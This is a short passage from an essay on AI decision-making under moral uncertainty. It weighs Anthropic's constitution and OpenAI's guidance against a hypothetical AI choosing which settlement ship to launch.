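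Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. Anthropic's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, says the central aim is for Claude to be a good and wise agent that handles real decisions skillfully, including under moral uncertainty and disagreement. *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'* quotes a passage that asks Claude to aim for "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions" rather than adopt a fixed ethical framework.

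Calibrated uncertainty is a sensible attitude to the principles that conflict over infinite outcomes, but it doesn't settle which ship an AI should launch. A model with the credences in the table above would still have to choose between averaging, voting and waiting, and decide what to do about a theory that gives no number. The OpenAI passages apply only indirectly, by instructing the model to ask someone, and they don't help that person decide. The constitution may not fully apply, since Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and says that some models built for specialized uses don't entirely fit it. An AI in charge of founding settlements could well be one of those models.
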